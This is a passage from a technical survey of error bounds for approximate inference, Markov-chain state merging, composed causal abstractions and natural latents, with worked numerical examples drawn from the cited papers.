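The bound also depends on ε, which the original paper did not derive from the structure of the system. *Exploiting the Architecture of Dynamic Systems* (Boyen and Koller, 1999) addresses this by analysing the KL divergence from the belief before simplification to the belief after it. For two clusters, this divergence is the mutual information between them, and for more clusters it is a sum of such terms. Because the clusters are independent at the start of the step, only correlations that arise during the step contribute. If the cars barely influence one another within a step, the divergence is small. It is an average over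 the observer's belief, whereas ε is an average over the exact belief. Boyen and Koller expected the two to be close when the observer's belief is accurate, but had not proved it.

Many parts are correlated mainly because they share a slowly changing influence, as cars share the overall traffic load. The observer can then include the load in every car's cluster and treat the cars as independent given the load. If M is the load before a step and M′ the load after it, the error bound gains the term H(M|M′) + H(M′|M), which is small if the load rarely changes. In the water plant, overlapping clusters of this kind reduced the average error from 0.006 to 0.0015, but they also reduced the speedup from 31-fold to 13-fold. In the theory, a slow shared variable makes each simplification more accurate, but it also joins the clusters that contain it into one large part, which may have a very small mixing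 rate.

Strong interactions can also be brief, as when one car brakes hard in front of another. Boyen and Koller suggest merging the affected clusters for a while and separating them once the correlation has faded. If two merged clusters each have a mixing rate of 0.1, at most 0.9 · 0.9 = 0.81 of the correlation remains after one step, and at most 1.5 percent after 20 steps.

### Approximate separability

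In *Approximate Separability for Weak Interaction in Dynamic Systems*, Pfeffer (2006) considers these bounds too weak to reflect how the method performs in practice. He asks when the belief about each part is accurate, even if the belief about their combination is not.

Suppose the next state Z of one part depends on the current states X and Y of two parts. The dependence is separable if

P(z|x,y) = w · P₁(z|x) + (1 − w) · P₂(z|y)

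for some weight w. When w is between 0 and 1, this is as if Z depended on only one of the two parts at each step, chosen at random. The distribution of Z then depends only on the separate distributions of X and Y, so discarding their correlation does no harm. An observer who only predicts, without new readings, gets the exact distribution of every part, however strongly the parts are correlated. Readings break this exactness, because a reading of Y may also be evidence about X through a correlation that the observer has discarded.

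Real systems are rarely separable, so Pfeffer defines a degree of separability α, the largest share of P(z|x,y) that can take the separable form. For yes-or-no variables, full separability means Y changes the probability of Z by the same amount whatever X is. In one example, Y raises that probability by 0.09 when X is true and lowers it by 0.09 when X is false. The degree of separability is 1 minus half the difference between these two effects, or 1 − 0.18/2 = 0.91.

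Parts that change slowly have a high degree of separability. If a part keeps its current value with probability at least κ whatever the other parts do, its degree of separability is at least κ. So a part with at most a one-in-a-thousand chance of changing at each step has a degree of at least 0.999, although its mixing rate may be only about 0.002. Predictions about such a part can be accurate even where the bound ε/γ is useless.

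Pfeffer tested small models with two hidden variables and one noisy reading, using 10,000 random sets of parameters. Separable models had very small errors even with readings, and models with a degree of separability of only 0.5 also did well. In a six-variable example, the dependences are separable when the variables are divided into three pairs, although the diagram appears to show two clusters of three. Using the pairs instead of the clusters reduced the average error in one variable's probability from 0.038 to 0.018.

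He also found that nearly all of the error came from ignoring old correlations when predicting the next state, and very little from ignoring them when using a reading. Separable models have only the second kind of error, which helps explain their accuracy. For a simple class of separable models, he proved an error bound that averaged 0.00066, while the actual error averaged 0.00024. This bound is far tighter than the general one, but it covers only two hidden yes-or-no variables.

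### Merging the states of a Markov chain

An observer can also simplify a system by merging its states into groups and tracking only the probability of each group. To recover a belief about individual states, the observer assumes that each group's probability is divided among its states in fixed proportions. The observer then repeats the same cycle of prediction and simplification as before, but without readings.

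Michel and Siegle (2024), in *Formal Error Bounds for the State Space Reduction of Markov Chains*, describe it with three matrices. P holds the transition probabilities between states, Π holds those between groups, and A holds the assumed proportions. Merging causes no new error if

ΠA = AP,

which means that moving between groups and then spreading the probability over states gives the same result as spreading it first and then moving. If the two sides are nearly equal, the chain is approximately lumpable, in one of several senses of that term. In total variation, each step adds an error of at most half the largest row sum of |ΠA − AP|.

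For example, suppose a system has four states in two pairs. At each step, it jumps to the first state of the other pair with probability 0.02 if it is in the first state of its own pair, and 0.01 if it is in the second. Otherwise, it moves to a random state within its own pair. If we merge each pair into one state and assume the two original states are equally likely, each step adds an error of at most 0.0075. Michel and Siegle's bound therefore grows by 0.0075 per step and exceeds 1, the largest possible total variation, after 134 steps.

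Michel (2025), in *Wasserstein error bounds for aggregations of continuous-time Markov chains*, improved this bound by including the way random dynamics shrink old errors:

next error ≤ merging error + (1 − κ) · current error.

In total variation, κ equals Boyen and Koller's γ. In the four-state example it is 0.02, so the error never exceeds 0.0075/0.02 = 0.375.

Michel's result also covers the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. This distance is useful when states have positions and small errors matter less than large ones. With it, however, κ can be negative because the dynamics may drive neighbouring states apart, and the bound then grows exponentially. The same danger exists for learned models that run on their own predictions. In one of Michel's examples, which merged a grid of 841 states into 225 groups,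 κ was about 0.2 and the bound levelled off at roughly 3.4 grid steps. Several more realistic models had a negative κ, often because of a small share of state pairs, and their bounds soon became useless.

When a model is used to choose actions, discounting can limit the error instead. *An Error Bound for Aggregation in Approximate Dynamic Programming* (Li and Bertsekas, 2025) studies decision problems in which a cost k steps ahead counts αᵏ times as much as a cost now. If the best achievable costs of states in the same group differ by at most ε, merging changes the estimated cost of any state by at most ε/(1 − α). With α = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, this bound is 0.1, the same figure as in the tracking example. The bound doesn't require random dynamics, but it does require each group's assumed proportions to include only states in that group. Li and Bertsekas show that it can fail otherwise, using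 a system that never leaves its starting state, which costs either 0 or 1 per step. Each group contains one state, but its costs are calculated from the other. Since ε is zero, the bound would allow no error, but with α = 0.9 the estimated cost of the zero-cost state is 5.3.

Michel traces the study of merging to work by Simon and Ando in 1961. Simon later argued that most complex systems are nearly decomposable, with "weak but not negligible" interactions between subsystems (quoted by Boyen and Koller). Such systems change quickly within subsystems and slowly between them. The four-state chain has this form, and its error is much smaller than the bound of 0.375. If the chain starts evenly spread over one pair of states, the error is 0.0075 after one step and about the same in the long run.

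The bound is so loose because it assumes every error fades at the slow rate of movement between pairs. Most of the merging error is in the proportions within a pair, and the fast dynamics erase that error within a step. If all jumps between pairs become ten times rarer, the merging error and γ both fall tenfold, so the bound stays at 0.375 while the actual long-run error falls to about 0.00075.

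## Simplifying a causal model in several steps

A causal model has to predict what a system will do when left alone and when someone intervenes, for instance by fixing a dial or running an advertisement. People often simplify such models in stages, checking each new version against the previous one. If every simplification is exact, the final model is also an exact simplification of the original. If the simplifications are only approximate, whether the final model is still a good approximation depends on how the modeller measures error. With KL divergence, two small errors can combine into a very large one.

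### When a coarse model matches a fine one

An interventional causal model consists of the diagram of a Bayesian network and a mechanism for each variable. The mechanism gives the variable's probabilities for every combination of values of its parents. An intervention such as do(T = 20) replaces the mechanism of T with the fixed value 20 and leaves every other mechanism unchanged. For example, a high thermometer reading is normally evidence about the air conditioning, but not if someone held a lighter next to the thermometer.

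*Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2018) gives an example with 99 voters and two campaign advertisements. The fine model has a variable for each voter, each advertisement and the total vote. The coarse model replaces the individual voters with the number of yes votes in each of three groups of 33, and replaces the total with the winner. All members of a group respond to the advertisements in the same way.

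For any choice of advertisements, there are two ways to predict the coarse outcome. We can run the fine model and add up the votes, or we can run the coarse model directly. The coarse model is an exact transformation of the fine one if both routes give the same probabilities for every permitted intervention i:

τ(P_fine(· | do(i))) = P_coarse(· | do(ω(i))).

Here τ translates fine outcomes into coarse ones, and ω translates interventions. The example permits interventions only on the advertisements. Forcing voter 3 to vote yes has no clear counterpart in a model that contains only group totals.

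Rubenstein and colleagues introduced this definition in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (2017) and proved that exact transformations compose. If a third model keeps only the advertisements and the winner, and it matches the group model exactly, it also matches the model of 99 voters exactly. The proof substitutes one equation into the other, which introduces no error because the substituted terms are equal.

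Exactness can mean little if the model permits few interventions. Beckers and Halpern describe two unrelated models, each with a single possible outcome and no permitted intervention except doing nothing. Each model is an exact transformation of the other. Beckers and Halpern therefore propose stricter definitions, beginning with one that must hold for every probability distribution over the outside influences on the fine model. They prove that transformations of this stricter kind also compose.

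### Two air conditioners

Rischel and Weichwald (2021), in *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models*, ask what happens when the steps are inexact. In their example, two air conditioners affect the temperature T of a room. Their settings A₁ and A₂ and the temperature all run from 1 to 100. On an ordinary day, each setting is equally likely and independent of the other. In the full model M, the probability that T = n is proportional to

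- 1/n² if both air conditioners are set to 100,
- 1/n³ if only the first is set to 100,
- 1/100ⁿ if the first has any other setting.

The first simplification, M′, removes the influence of A₂. It predicts T from A₁ alone, averaging over all settings of A₂. The second, M″, removes the influence of A₁ as well and always predicts the overall distribution of T.

Now suppose someone sets both air conditioners to 100. Rischel and Weichwald calculate a KL divergence of 0.22 nats from M to M′ and 0.39 nats from M′ to M″. These add up to 0.61 nats, but the divergence from M to M″ is 1.52 nats.

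The formulas give these probabilities when both settings are 100:

| Temperature | M | M′ | M″ | ln(M′/M″) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.612 | 0.830 | 0.988 | −0.17 |
| 2 | 0.153 | 0.104 | 0.011 | 2.27 |
| 3 | 0.068 | 0.031 | 0.0004 | 4.33 |
| 4 or more | 0.168 | 0.035 | 0.0003 | 4.60 |

The last column shows how much the second simplification costs at each temperature. It costs a lot at high temperatures, because M″ treats them as almost impossible. The KL divergence from M′ to M″ averages this column using the probabilities in M′, where temperatures above 1 occur only 17 percent of the time. That average is 0.39. In M they occur 39 percent of the time, and the same column averages 1.30. The full divergence uses the second average:

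D(M‖M″) = D(M‖M′) + Σ P_M(t) · ln[P_M′(t)/P_M″(t)] = 0.22 + 1.30 = 1.52.

So the first simplification hides most of the error that the second introduces. It makes high temperatures look rare, so a model that nearly rules them out looks acceptable. The machine part in the first section failed for the same reason.

Both air conditioners are set to 100 on only one ordinary day in 10,000. Averaged over ordinary days, the KL errors add exactly, by the additive law for towers of summaries, and total only about 0.0044 nats. The law doesn't help here, because an intervention can choose a setting that has almost no weight in that average.

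Rischel and Weichwald also prove that D(r‖p) can be infinite even when D(r‖q) and D(q‖p) are both finite. Their example uses three distributions over the positive whole numbers: r(x) proportional to 1/x², q(x) proportional to 1/x³, and p(x) = 1/2ˣ. The logarithm of q/p grows roughly in proportion to x, and the average of x is finite under q but infinite under r, so D(q‖p) is finite while D(r‖p) is infinite.

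To make the divergence of each step small, they move r and p towards q until each differs from it noticeably only at very large values of x. Both divergences then shrink towards zero, but the divergence from the new r to the new p stays infinite. Limiting x to values up to some large N makes all three divergences finite. For any ε > 0 and any K, they can choose the distributions so that each step has a divergence below ε but the two steps combined have a divergence above K, which is an error blowup.

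### An error that adds up

The remedy that Rischel and Weichwald propose is to change the measure of error, a repair that also helps with latent variables. They build a category, a mathematical structure made up of objects and of transformations that compose. The objects are causal models with finitely many variables and values. A transformation from a fine model to a coarse one has three parts:

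1. an assignment of every fine variable to a coarse variable,
2. a measurement function, which calculates each coarse value from the fine values assigned to it,
3. an intervention kernel, which gives the probabilities of the different ways to carry out a coarse intervention in the fine model.

The kernel matters because coarse interventions are often ambiguous. A doctor can change a patient's total cholesterol by changing its low-density or high-density part, and these changes affect health differently. A model that contains only total cholesterol may work well if the kernel covers only a few similar diets, but its error will be large if the kernel covers diets with very different effects.

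To find the error of a transformation, take a coarse intervention and predict its outcome in two ways. One prediction comes directly from the coarse model. For the other, draw a fine intervention from the kernel, run the fine model and apply the measurement function. The error is the Jensen–Shannon distance between the two predictions, the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence, for the worst possible coarse intervention. Rischel and Weichwald prove that

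error(M → M″) ≤ error(M → M′) + error(M′ → M″).

The proof starts with a prediction for M″ made by translating down to M, running M, and translating the result back up. Replacing the part that runs M with M′ changes the innermost prediction by at most the first error. The translation up to M″ cannot increase this change, because processing two distributions in the same way never moves them further apart. Replacing M′ with M″ then changes the prediction by at most the second error. By the triangle inequality, the total change is at most the sum of the two errors.

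For the air conditioners, the two steps have errors of 0.20 and 0.22. Combined, the steps have an error of 0.37, which is less than the sum of their separate errors, 0.42. These figures use natural logarithms, so the largest possible distance is √(ln 2), or about 0.83.

The bound can therefore become useless after a few steps. If each step has an error of 0.2, the bound exceeds 0.83 at the fifth step. Because the error is the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence, the bound on the total divergence grows with the square of the number of steps. If each of ten steps has a divergence of δ, the theorem bounds the total divergence by 100δ, not 10δ.

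The Jensen–Shannon distance is also less sensitive to the mistake that matters here, which is that M″ underestimates the probability of high temperatures. When both air conditioners are set to 100, M gives temperatures of 4 or more a probability of 17 percent, nearly 500 times what M″ gives them. If M″ gave them zero probability, the KL divergence would be infinite, but the Jensen–Shannon distance would barely change. KL divergence is therefore more useful to someone who has to prepare for high temperatures, even though the divergence over several steps can exceed the sum of the divergences for each step.

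Other distances would work too, if they satisfy the triangle inequality and never increase when both distributions are processed in the same way. The distance doesn't have to be symmetric. Rischel and Weichwald suggest that an asymmetric one could be reasonable, since it is meant to measure how bad it is to predict one distribution when the other is true.

### Errors relative to reality

The theorem compares models with each other, but even the most detailed one describes the world imperfectly. Rischel and Weichwald describe a game that would measure the gap between that model and reality. Player A chooses an intervention and tells player B what it is. A then flips a coin to decide whether to carry out the intervention in reality or simulate it with the model. B sees the outcome and states a probability that it is real. B scores 1 plus the base-2 logarithm of the probability given to the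 correct answer, so an uninformed guess of one half scores zero.

B's best expected score is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between model and reality, in bits. If it is e(M) for the detailed model and e(M′) for the simplified one, then

√e(M′) ≤ √e(M) + error(M → M′),

with the last term also calculated in base 2. Suppose the detailed model scores 0.01 and the simplification has an error of 0.2. The simplified model then scores at most (0.1 + 0.2)² = 0.09, and nobody has to repeat the experiments. This requires both models to refer to the same physical measurements and interventions, a condition that Rischel and Weichwald state only informally.

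### Distances between outcomes

The Jensen–Shannon distance ignores how different two outcomes are, so confusing a temperature of 20 with 21 counts as much as confusing 20 with 90. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern, 2019) instead lets the modeller choose a distance between outcomes. In its basic definition, the models are deterministic once the outside influences are fixed. The error is the largest distance between the outcomes of the two routes, over all permitted interventions and outside influences.

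Their running example is El Niño, a warming of the equatorial Pacific. Chalupka and colleagues had earlier reduced detailed maps of wind and sea temperature to a causal model with two coarse variables. One state of the temperature variable corresponded to El Niño. The model's predictions matched the detailed maps only approximately.

With this kind of error, the order of the steps matters. If we first make an exact abstraction and then approximate the coarse model to within α, the total error is at most α. If we first approximate the fine model to within α and then make an exact abstraction, the bound is kα, where k is the largest factor by which the abstraction multiplies the distance between the predictions of the fine model and its approximation. Beckers and colleagues give the ideal gas law as an example of approximating first: physicists assume frictionless, elastic collisions and then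 replace the particles' kinetic energy with temperature.

The factor k can be large when the coarse variable has a threshold. Suppose an alarm sounds at 30 degrees, and two fine models predict 29.99 and 30.01. Their predictions differ by 0.02 degrees, but the alarm is off in one model and on in the other. If we count that as a distance of 1, k is at least 50.

The same reasoning covers a chain of inexact abstractions. If each has an error of α and each map stretches distances by at most k, the total after n steps is at most

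α · (1 + k + k² + … + kⁿ⁻¹).

For k = 1, this is nα. For k = 2, ten steps give 1,023α. Rischel and Weichwald note that their theorem also holds for distances of this kind, such as the Wasserstein distance, but only if no map stretches distances.

We can't always choose the safer order. Beckers and colleagues prove that when the coarse model merges each group of fine variables into one coarse variable, we can always change the fine model's equations so that the coarse model abstracts it exactly. This splits the inexact abstraction into an approximation followed by an exact abstraction, which is the order with the factor k. Splitting it into an exact abstraction followed by an approximation can be impossible. In the chain X₁ → X₂ → X₃, merging X₁ and X₃ produces a variable that both influences X₂ and depends on it, and no model without loops can represent that exactly.

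Rischel and Weichwald object that a distance between outcomes forces modellers to decide how much newly invented variables matter before they know whether those variables are useful. If modellers know what the model is for, they can test it on that task directly. The objection is fair when the purpose is unknown. But a single known use, such as predicting temperature to the nearest degree, often suggests a natural distance, and treating all mistakes alike then discards useful information.

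### Testing one link at a time

*Quantifying Consistency and Information Loss for Causal Abstraction Learning* (Zennaro, Turrini and Damoulas, 2023) shows that a coarse model can be inaccurate as a whole even if every causal link tested has zero error. The theorem about stacked models doesn't cover testing a model one link at a time.

Consider a house where cold and mild days are equally common. The thermostat turns the heating on when it is cold and off when it is mild, and the residents are comfortable if the heating suits the weather. In the fine model, weather affects comfort both directly and through the heating. The coarse model drops the direct arrow, leaving

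weather → heating → comfort.

The coarse model perfectly predicts the effect of the weather on the heating and the effect of the heating on comfort. The residents are comfortable on half of all days whether someone forces the heating on or off, so the coarse model gives comfort a probability of one half in either case.

But when it chains the two links, it predicts that cold weather leaves the residents comfortable half the time, although they are always comfortable because the thermostat responds. The two separate errors are zero, but the combined Jensen–Shannon error is 0.46 on the scale used for the air conditioners, so no relaxation factor exists.

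Zennaro and colleagues explain that the two links come from different altered versions of the fine model. We cut the heating off from the weather to measure the heating's effect, but that connection is intact when the weather acts through the thermostat. The separate link probabilities don't include how the two situations are related.

They find the same problem with joint interventions. Suppose a hallway light is on when exactly one of two switches is up, and each switch is equally likely to be up or down. A coarse model in which the light is equally likely to be on or off is exactly right when someone sets one switch, but wrong when someone sets both, because the two switches together determine the light.

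These failures don't contradict Rischel and Weichwald's theorem, because their error measure covers every intervention on the coarse model and would detect both problems. But checking every intervention takes a lot of computation. Zennaro and colleagues pair every set of causes with every non-overlapping set of effects, which gives 57,002 pairs for a coarse model with ten variables. They also consider a much smaller set of tests, which checks each variable only against its parents in the coarse model. Those tests would find no error in the thermostat example.

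### Consistent models that say little

A model can also be perfectly consistent but useless. If a coarse model merges everything into one variable with one value, both routes always give that value, so its consistency error is zero. Judged by consistency alone, this model scores better than the simplified model of smoking and health that Zennaro and colleagues compare it with, which has an error of about 0.385 relative to a more detailed model of lung cancer.

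They therefore add a measure of information loss, which translates the coarse prediction back into the fine variables before comparing. It is never smaller than the consistency error, and it also obeys the triangle inequality along a chain of models. The translation spreads probability evenly over all fine values that the coarse model merges, which may be physically unrealistic.

The two measures can favor different models. In a simulation, Zennaro and colleagues chose one coarse model of smoking and health for its consistency and another for its low information loss, then used each to replace part of a larger model that predicts car accidents. For smokers, the full model gave an accident probability of 0.77. The model chosen for low information loss gave 0.68, and the one chosen for consistency gave 0.34. But the consistent model predicted the coarse health index of non-smokers to within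 0.01, while the other model was off by about 0.09.

### Matching mechanisms, and neural networks

*Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (Lorenz and Tull, 2026) brings many of these definitions into one framework. It treats an abstraction as a natural transformation, a standard idea from category theory. For every question the coarse model can answer, translating the input and then using the coarse model must give the same result as using the fine model and then translating the output. Exact transformations and several definitions from research on neural networks are special cases. The framework also covers quantum circuits, so it may help people explain quantum AI systems with ordinary causal models.

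Lorenz and Tull's basic equation is exact, and they refer readers to Rischel and Weichwald for error bounds. They also define a stronger kind of abstraction, which requires each coarse mechanism, and not just each answer, to match a corresponding piece of the fine model. The mechanisms can then be chained, because the translation passes through each of them in turn. The thermostat model fails this requirement because its coarse mechanism for comfort doesn't depend on the weather, while the fine mechanism does.

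An approximate version seems possible. Suppose each coarse mechanism is within a small Jensen–Shannon distance of its fine counterpart for every combination of the fine mechanism's inputs. If we replace the mechanisms one at a time and apply Rischel and Weichwald's rule at each step, the total error is at most the sum of these distances. Requiring closeness for every combination of inputs is demanding, and Lorenz and Tull leave open how often typical abstractions satisfy even the exact version of this condition.

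Interpretability research, which tries to explain what happens inside neural networks, is one of the main uses they describe. The fine model is a trained network, whose every calculation researchers can inspect, and the coarse model is a causal explanation that people can follow. Researchers could first reduce a network to an algorithm with a few dozen variables and then reduce that algorithm to a few steps. Rischel and Weichwald's theorem would bound the error of the short explanation relative to the network, but only given the worst error of each reduction over all coarse interventions. An average over typical inputs could be far lower than that worst error. For the air conditioners, the first simplification has an error of about 0.00002 nats on an average day and 0.22 nats when someone sets both dials to 100.

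## Translating one agent's concepts into another's

Anyone who simplifies a causal model knows how its coarse variables relate to the fine ones, but two agents who learn about the same world separately don't know how their variables relate to each other's. They may predict the same observations with entirely different latents. Wentworth and Lorell prove that one agent's natural latent is a function of any latent that the other agent uses to explain the same observations. Small errors in the theorem's conditions simply add up, but only if both agents make exactly the same predictions. If the predictions differ slightly, the result can fail completely.

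### Mediation and redundancy

Let X₁ and X₂ be two observations, such as the first 500 and the last 500 rolls of a die with an unknown bias. A latent Λ is natural over them if it satisfies two conditions, mediation and redundancy. Mediation requires X₁ and X₂ to be independent given Λ, and its error is I(X₁;X₂|Λ). Redundancy requires each observation alone to give as much information about Λ as both together, so its errors are I(Λ;X₂|X₁) and I(Λ;X₁|X₂).

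The bias of the die satisfies mediation exactly. It satisfies redundancy approximately, because either half of the rolls gives nearly the same estimate.

A latent fails mediation if it contains too little information, and fails redundancy if it contains too much. If Λ records only whether the die favours even numbers, the two halves still share a lot of other information about the bias, so mediation fails. If Λ is the full list of the first 500 rolls, it mediates perfectly because it is X₁ itself, but redundancy fails because nobody can work out that list from the last 500 rolls.

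Wentworth and Lorell also expect natural latents in systems where one part barely changes and another quickly loses its dependence on its past. The four-state Markov chain in the section on tracking is a small example, since it moves at random within a pair of states and rarely jumps to the other pair. Suppose the chain is equally likely to start in any of the four states, and let Λ be the pair it starts in. As a latent between the current state and the next one, Λ has a mediation error of 0.0012 bits, and the next state leaves 0.098 bits of uncertainty about Λ.

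The theorem uses a stricter form of redundancy, which requires each observation to determine Λ almost completely, so that H(Λ|X₁) and H(Λ|X₂) are both small. This makes Λ a deterministic latent. The exact bias of a die does not qualify because its decimals are endless, but a sufficiently rounded version can.

### The translation theorem

Suppose Alice and Bob assign the same probability to every combination of X₁ and X₂. Alice has a latent Λ, and Bob has a latent M that mediates between the observations. Then

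H(Λ|M) ≤ I(X₁;X₂|M) + H(Λ|X₁) + H(Λ|X₂).

The left side is the uncertainty that remains about Alice's latent once Bob's is known. The right side is Bob's mediation error plus Alice's two redundancy errors. If all three errors are zero, Alice's latent is a function of Bob's.

This is an inequality from the section on deriving independences, and it holds because anything X₁ and X₂ share, including Λ, has to pass through M. The proof splits the uncertainty about Λ into the part that X₁ would remove and the part that would remain:

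H(Λ|M) = I(Λ;X₁|M) + H(Λ|X₁,M).

The last term is at most H(Λ|X₁). For the other term, the chain rule gives

I(Λ;X₁|M) ≤ I(X₁;X₂,Λ|M) = I(X₁;X₂|M) + I(X₁;Λ|X₂,M) ≤ I(X₁;X₂|M) + H(Λ|X₂).

Wentworth and Lorell reach the result by merging diagrams. If the mediation error is at most ε and each redundancy error is at most δ, their bound is ε + 2δ.

They apply the theorem to the two batches of 1,000 coin flips from the first section, where the second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the median of the first. The coin's bias is an exact mediator, so it leaves at most 2 · 0.058 ≈ 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the median. But the first batch determines its own median exactly, so one of the two redundancy errors is zero and the bound falls to 0.058 bits. The actual uncertainty given the bias is about 0.041 bits.

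Alice's latent Λ must satisfy redundancy if every mediator Bob might use is guaranteed to determine it to within ε bits. X₁ and X₂ are both mediators, so Bob could use either as his latent. The guarantee therefore requires each of them to determine Λ to within ε bits, which is the redundancy condition. So natural latents are the only mediating latents with this guarantee.

Bob's latent can contain far more than Alice's, since it only has to mediate. If it is also natural, each latent nearly determines the other. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that people and AI systems could use words for natural latents and expect those words to be translatable. A scientist could also use natural latents to keep a concept usable under future theories. The concept will be a function of a new theory's latents if that theory makes the same predictions about two parts of the world and explains all the dependence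 between them.

The proof needs a joint distribution for two latents from separate models. We can build one by drawing the observations from the distribution that Alice and Bob share, then drawing each latent from its owner's model given those observations. Bob's mediation error is then the same in the joint distribution as in his own model. If Alice and Bob disagree about the distribution of the observations, his error can be very large under her distribution even when it is tiny under his.

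### One thousand rolls or two blocks

A single roll says almost nothing about a die's bias, so the bias is not redundant over 1,000 separate rolls in the strict sense. A weaker condition does hold: any 999 of the rolls give a good estimate. For n observations, if the mediation error is ε and all the observations except Xᵢ leave δᵢ bits of uncertainty about Λ, the same argument gives

H(Λ|M) ≤ (n − 1) · ε + δ₁ + … + δₙ.

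The bound grows with n because the argument treats the observations one at a time and accumulates an error from each.

For example, suppose that a die's chance of landing on an even number is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and let Λ be whether that chance exceeds one half. On average, 999 rolls leave 0.041 bits of uncertainty about Λ. If Bob's latent is the exact chance, then ε is zero and the bound is 1,000 · 0.041 = 41 bits, which is useless because Λ is only one bit.

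Wentworth and Lorell remedy this by treating the rolls as two observations of 500 each. Each observation leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty, somewhat more than 999 rolls leave, but the bound adds only two such terms and comes to 0.12 bits.

Even after all 1,000 rolls, 0.041 bits of uncertainty remain, and most of the 41 bits come from counting that same uncertainty a thousand times. The last roll reduces the uncertainty by only about 0.00002 bits. A more careful proof counts the remaining uncertainty once and adds these small reductions, which total 0.02 bits. Its bound is 0.062 bits, so here it lowers the bound even more than using blocks does.

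In other cases the growth is real. Suppose everyone knows that a coin is fair, and let Λ be the majority result of 1,001 flips. The flips are independent, so an empty latent is an exact mediator. Any 1,000 flips settle the majority unless they are tied, which happens 2.5 percent of the time, so each of the 1,001 redundancy errors is only 0.025 bits. But the empty latent contains no information about the majority, so the theorem's conclusion fails by a full bit, 40 times each redundancy error. Splitting the flips into two blocks shows the problem. Half of the flips leave about 0.72 bits of uncertainty about the overall majority, so the majority was never widely shared information.

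Larger blocks do not remove every error. *Approximate natural latents have exact prices* (2026) considers two people who each observe a long run of rolls from the same biased die, and gives the calculation for the two-sided case, a coin. Adding the second run to the first doubles the data and halves the variance of the estimated bias. Halving the variance corresponds to half a bit of information about the bias, so the error, I(Λ;X₂|X₁), stays near half a bit however long the runs are. A six-sided die has five free probabilities, so by the same reasoning its error is about 2.5 bits.

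The bias is still an acceptable latent. A version of the theorem for noisy latents bounds the information about the observations that Alice's latent has and Bob's lacks. For the coin, that bound is two half-bits, so translation can lose at most one bit, however many flips there are. But the information that the bias and the flips share keeps growing, from about 4.4 bits after 1,000 flips in total to 9.4 bits after a million.

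### Why useful natural latents are approximate

If a latent satisfies strict redundancy exactly, Alice can compute it from X₁ and Bob can compute it from X₂, and they always get the same answer. In symbols,

Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂).

Suppose every combination of values has positive probability. Then any value of X₁ can occur with any value of X₂, so f₁ and f₂ have to agree on every pair. This is possible only if both are constant. The weaker form of redundancy has the same consequence. It requires P(λ|x₁) = P(λ|x₁,x₂) = P(λ|x₂) for every possible pair, so the distribution of Λ cannot depend on the observations at all. An exactly redundant latent in such a world carries no information about the observations. (The intersection axiom fails to survive approximation for a closely related reason.)

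A little noise is enough to create such a world. In an example from *Two classical answers to what do two variables share* (2026), X₁ is a fair bit and X₂ is a copy of it, except that 1 percent of the time X₂ is a fresh random bit instead. Because of the noise, the number of common bits that both observers can compute with certainty falls from one to zero, although their mutual information falls only from 1 bit to 0.955. The approximate definition is much less sensitive to the noise. If Λ is X₁, mediation is exact and the redundancy error is 0.045 bits.

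How small the errors can be depends on the observations. The chain rule links them for every latent and every distribution:

I(Λ;X₁|X₂) + I(Λ;X₂|X₁) = I(Λ;X₁,X₂) − I(X₁;X₂) + I(X₁;X₂|Λ).

The redundancy errors therefore add up to the information the latent contains beyond what the observations share, plus any dependence between the observations that it leaves unexplained. A latent that explains all the dependence often has to contain more information than the observations share.

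*Approximate natural latents have exact prices* works out the best possible trade-off between mediation and redundancy errors when X₁ and X₂ are jointly Gaussian, as two noisy measurements of one quantity often are. At a correlation of 0.9, the measurements share 1.2 bits of information, and any exact mediator has a redundancy error of at least 0.46 bits for one of them. If we allow some mediation error, we can keep it and both redundancy errors down to 0.18 bits each, but no latent can get all three below that.

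As the correlation between the measurements approaches 1, these errors rise toward 0.5 and 0.21 bits. They drop to zero only when the measurements are identical. However, the information the measurements share grows without limit as the correlation approaches 1, so the errors become a shrinking fraction of it.

### The tiny-mixtures counterexample

So far Alice and Bob have made identical predictions. Real agents rarely do, so we want a theorem that nearly equal predictions imply nearly equivalent latents. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (Wentworth, 2024) shows that no such theorem holds if we measure the difference between predictions by KL divergence.

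Suppose someone sends a random string of a million bits, X₁, through a channel, and a million bits, X₂, come out. Under the first hypothesis, the channel works and X₂ is identical to X₁. Under the second, the channel is broken and X₂ is a random string independent of X₁. Alice is almost certain that the channel works and gives a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰, or about one in 10¹⁵, that it is broken. Bob gives the same tiny probability that it works.

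Alice uses the string X₁ as her latent, and Bob uses an empty latent. Each choice is almost perfectly natural under its owner's predictions:

| | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Latent | the string X₁ | empty |
| Mediation error | 0 | 9 × 10⁻¹⁰ bits |
| Largest redundancy error | 9 × 10⁻¹⁰ bits | 0 |
| Information about X₁ | 1,000,000 bits | 0 |

Both nonzero errors come from a 2⁻⁵⁰ chance that a million bits behave in the unexpected way, and 2⁻⁵⁰ · 10⁶ is about 9 × 10⁻¹⁰.

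The KL divergence between Alice's and Bob's predictions is about 50 bits in either direction. Alice expects the two strings to match and gives each matching pair a probability of about 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰. Bob gives each matching pair about 2⁻⁵⁰ times that probability, so the logarithm of the ratio is 50. Bob expects the strings to differ, and Alice gives each differing pair 2⁻⁵⁰ times the probability that he does. The latents are a million bits apart, 20,000 times the divergence.

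No fixed multiple would be large enough. With strings of N bits and a mixing weight of 2⁻ᵏ, the divergence is about k bits, the errors are about N · 2⁻ᵏ, and the latents differ by N bits. If N is 2⁵⁰ and k is 100, the errors are below 10⁻¹⁵ and the divergence is 100 bits, but the latents differ by about 10¹⁵ bits.

The counterexample is consistent with the translation theorem. Under Alice's predictions, Bob's empty latent leaves a million bits of dependence unexplained, so the theorem's bound is also about a million bits.

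### Replies to the counterexample

One reply is that Alice and Bob don't nearly agree. Wentworth points out that their distributions look very different, and that a moderate KL divergence may be a poor sign of closeness. The total variation distance between the distributions is almost 1, the maximum. Wentworth is reluctant to give up KL divergence because it fits naturally in thermodynamics, to which he hopes to connect the theory. A later post on natural latents, *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence*, tries the Jensen–Shannon divergence instead but leaves open which measure is right.

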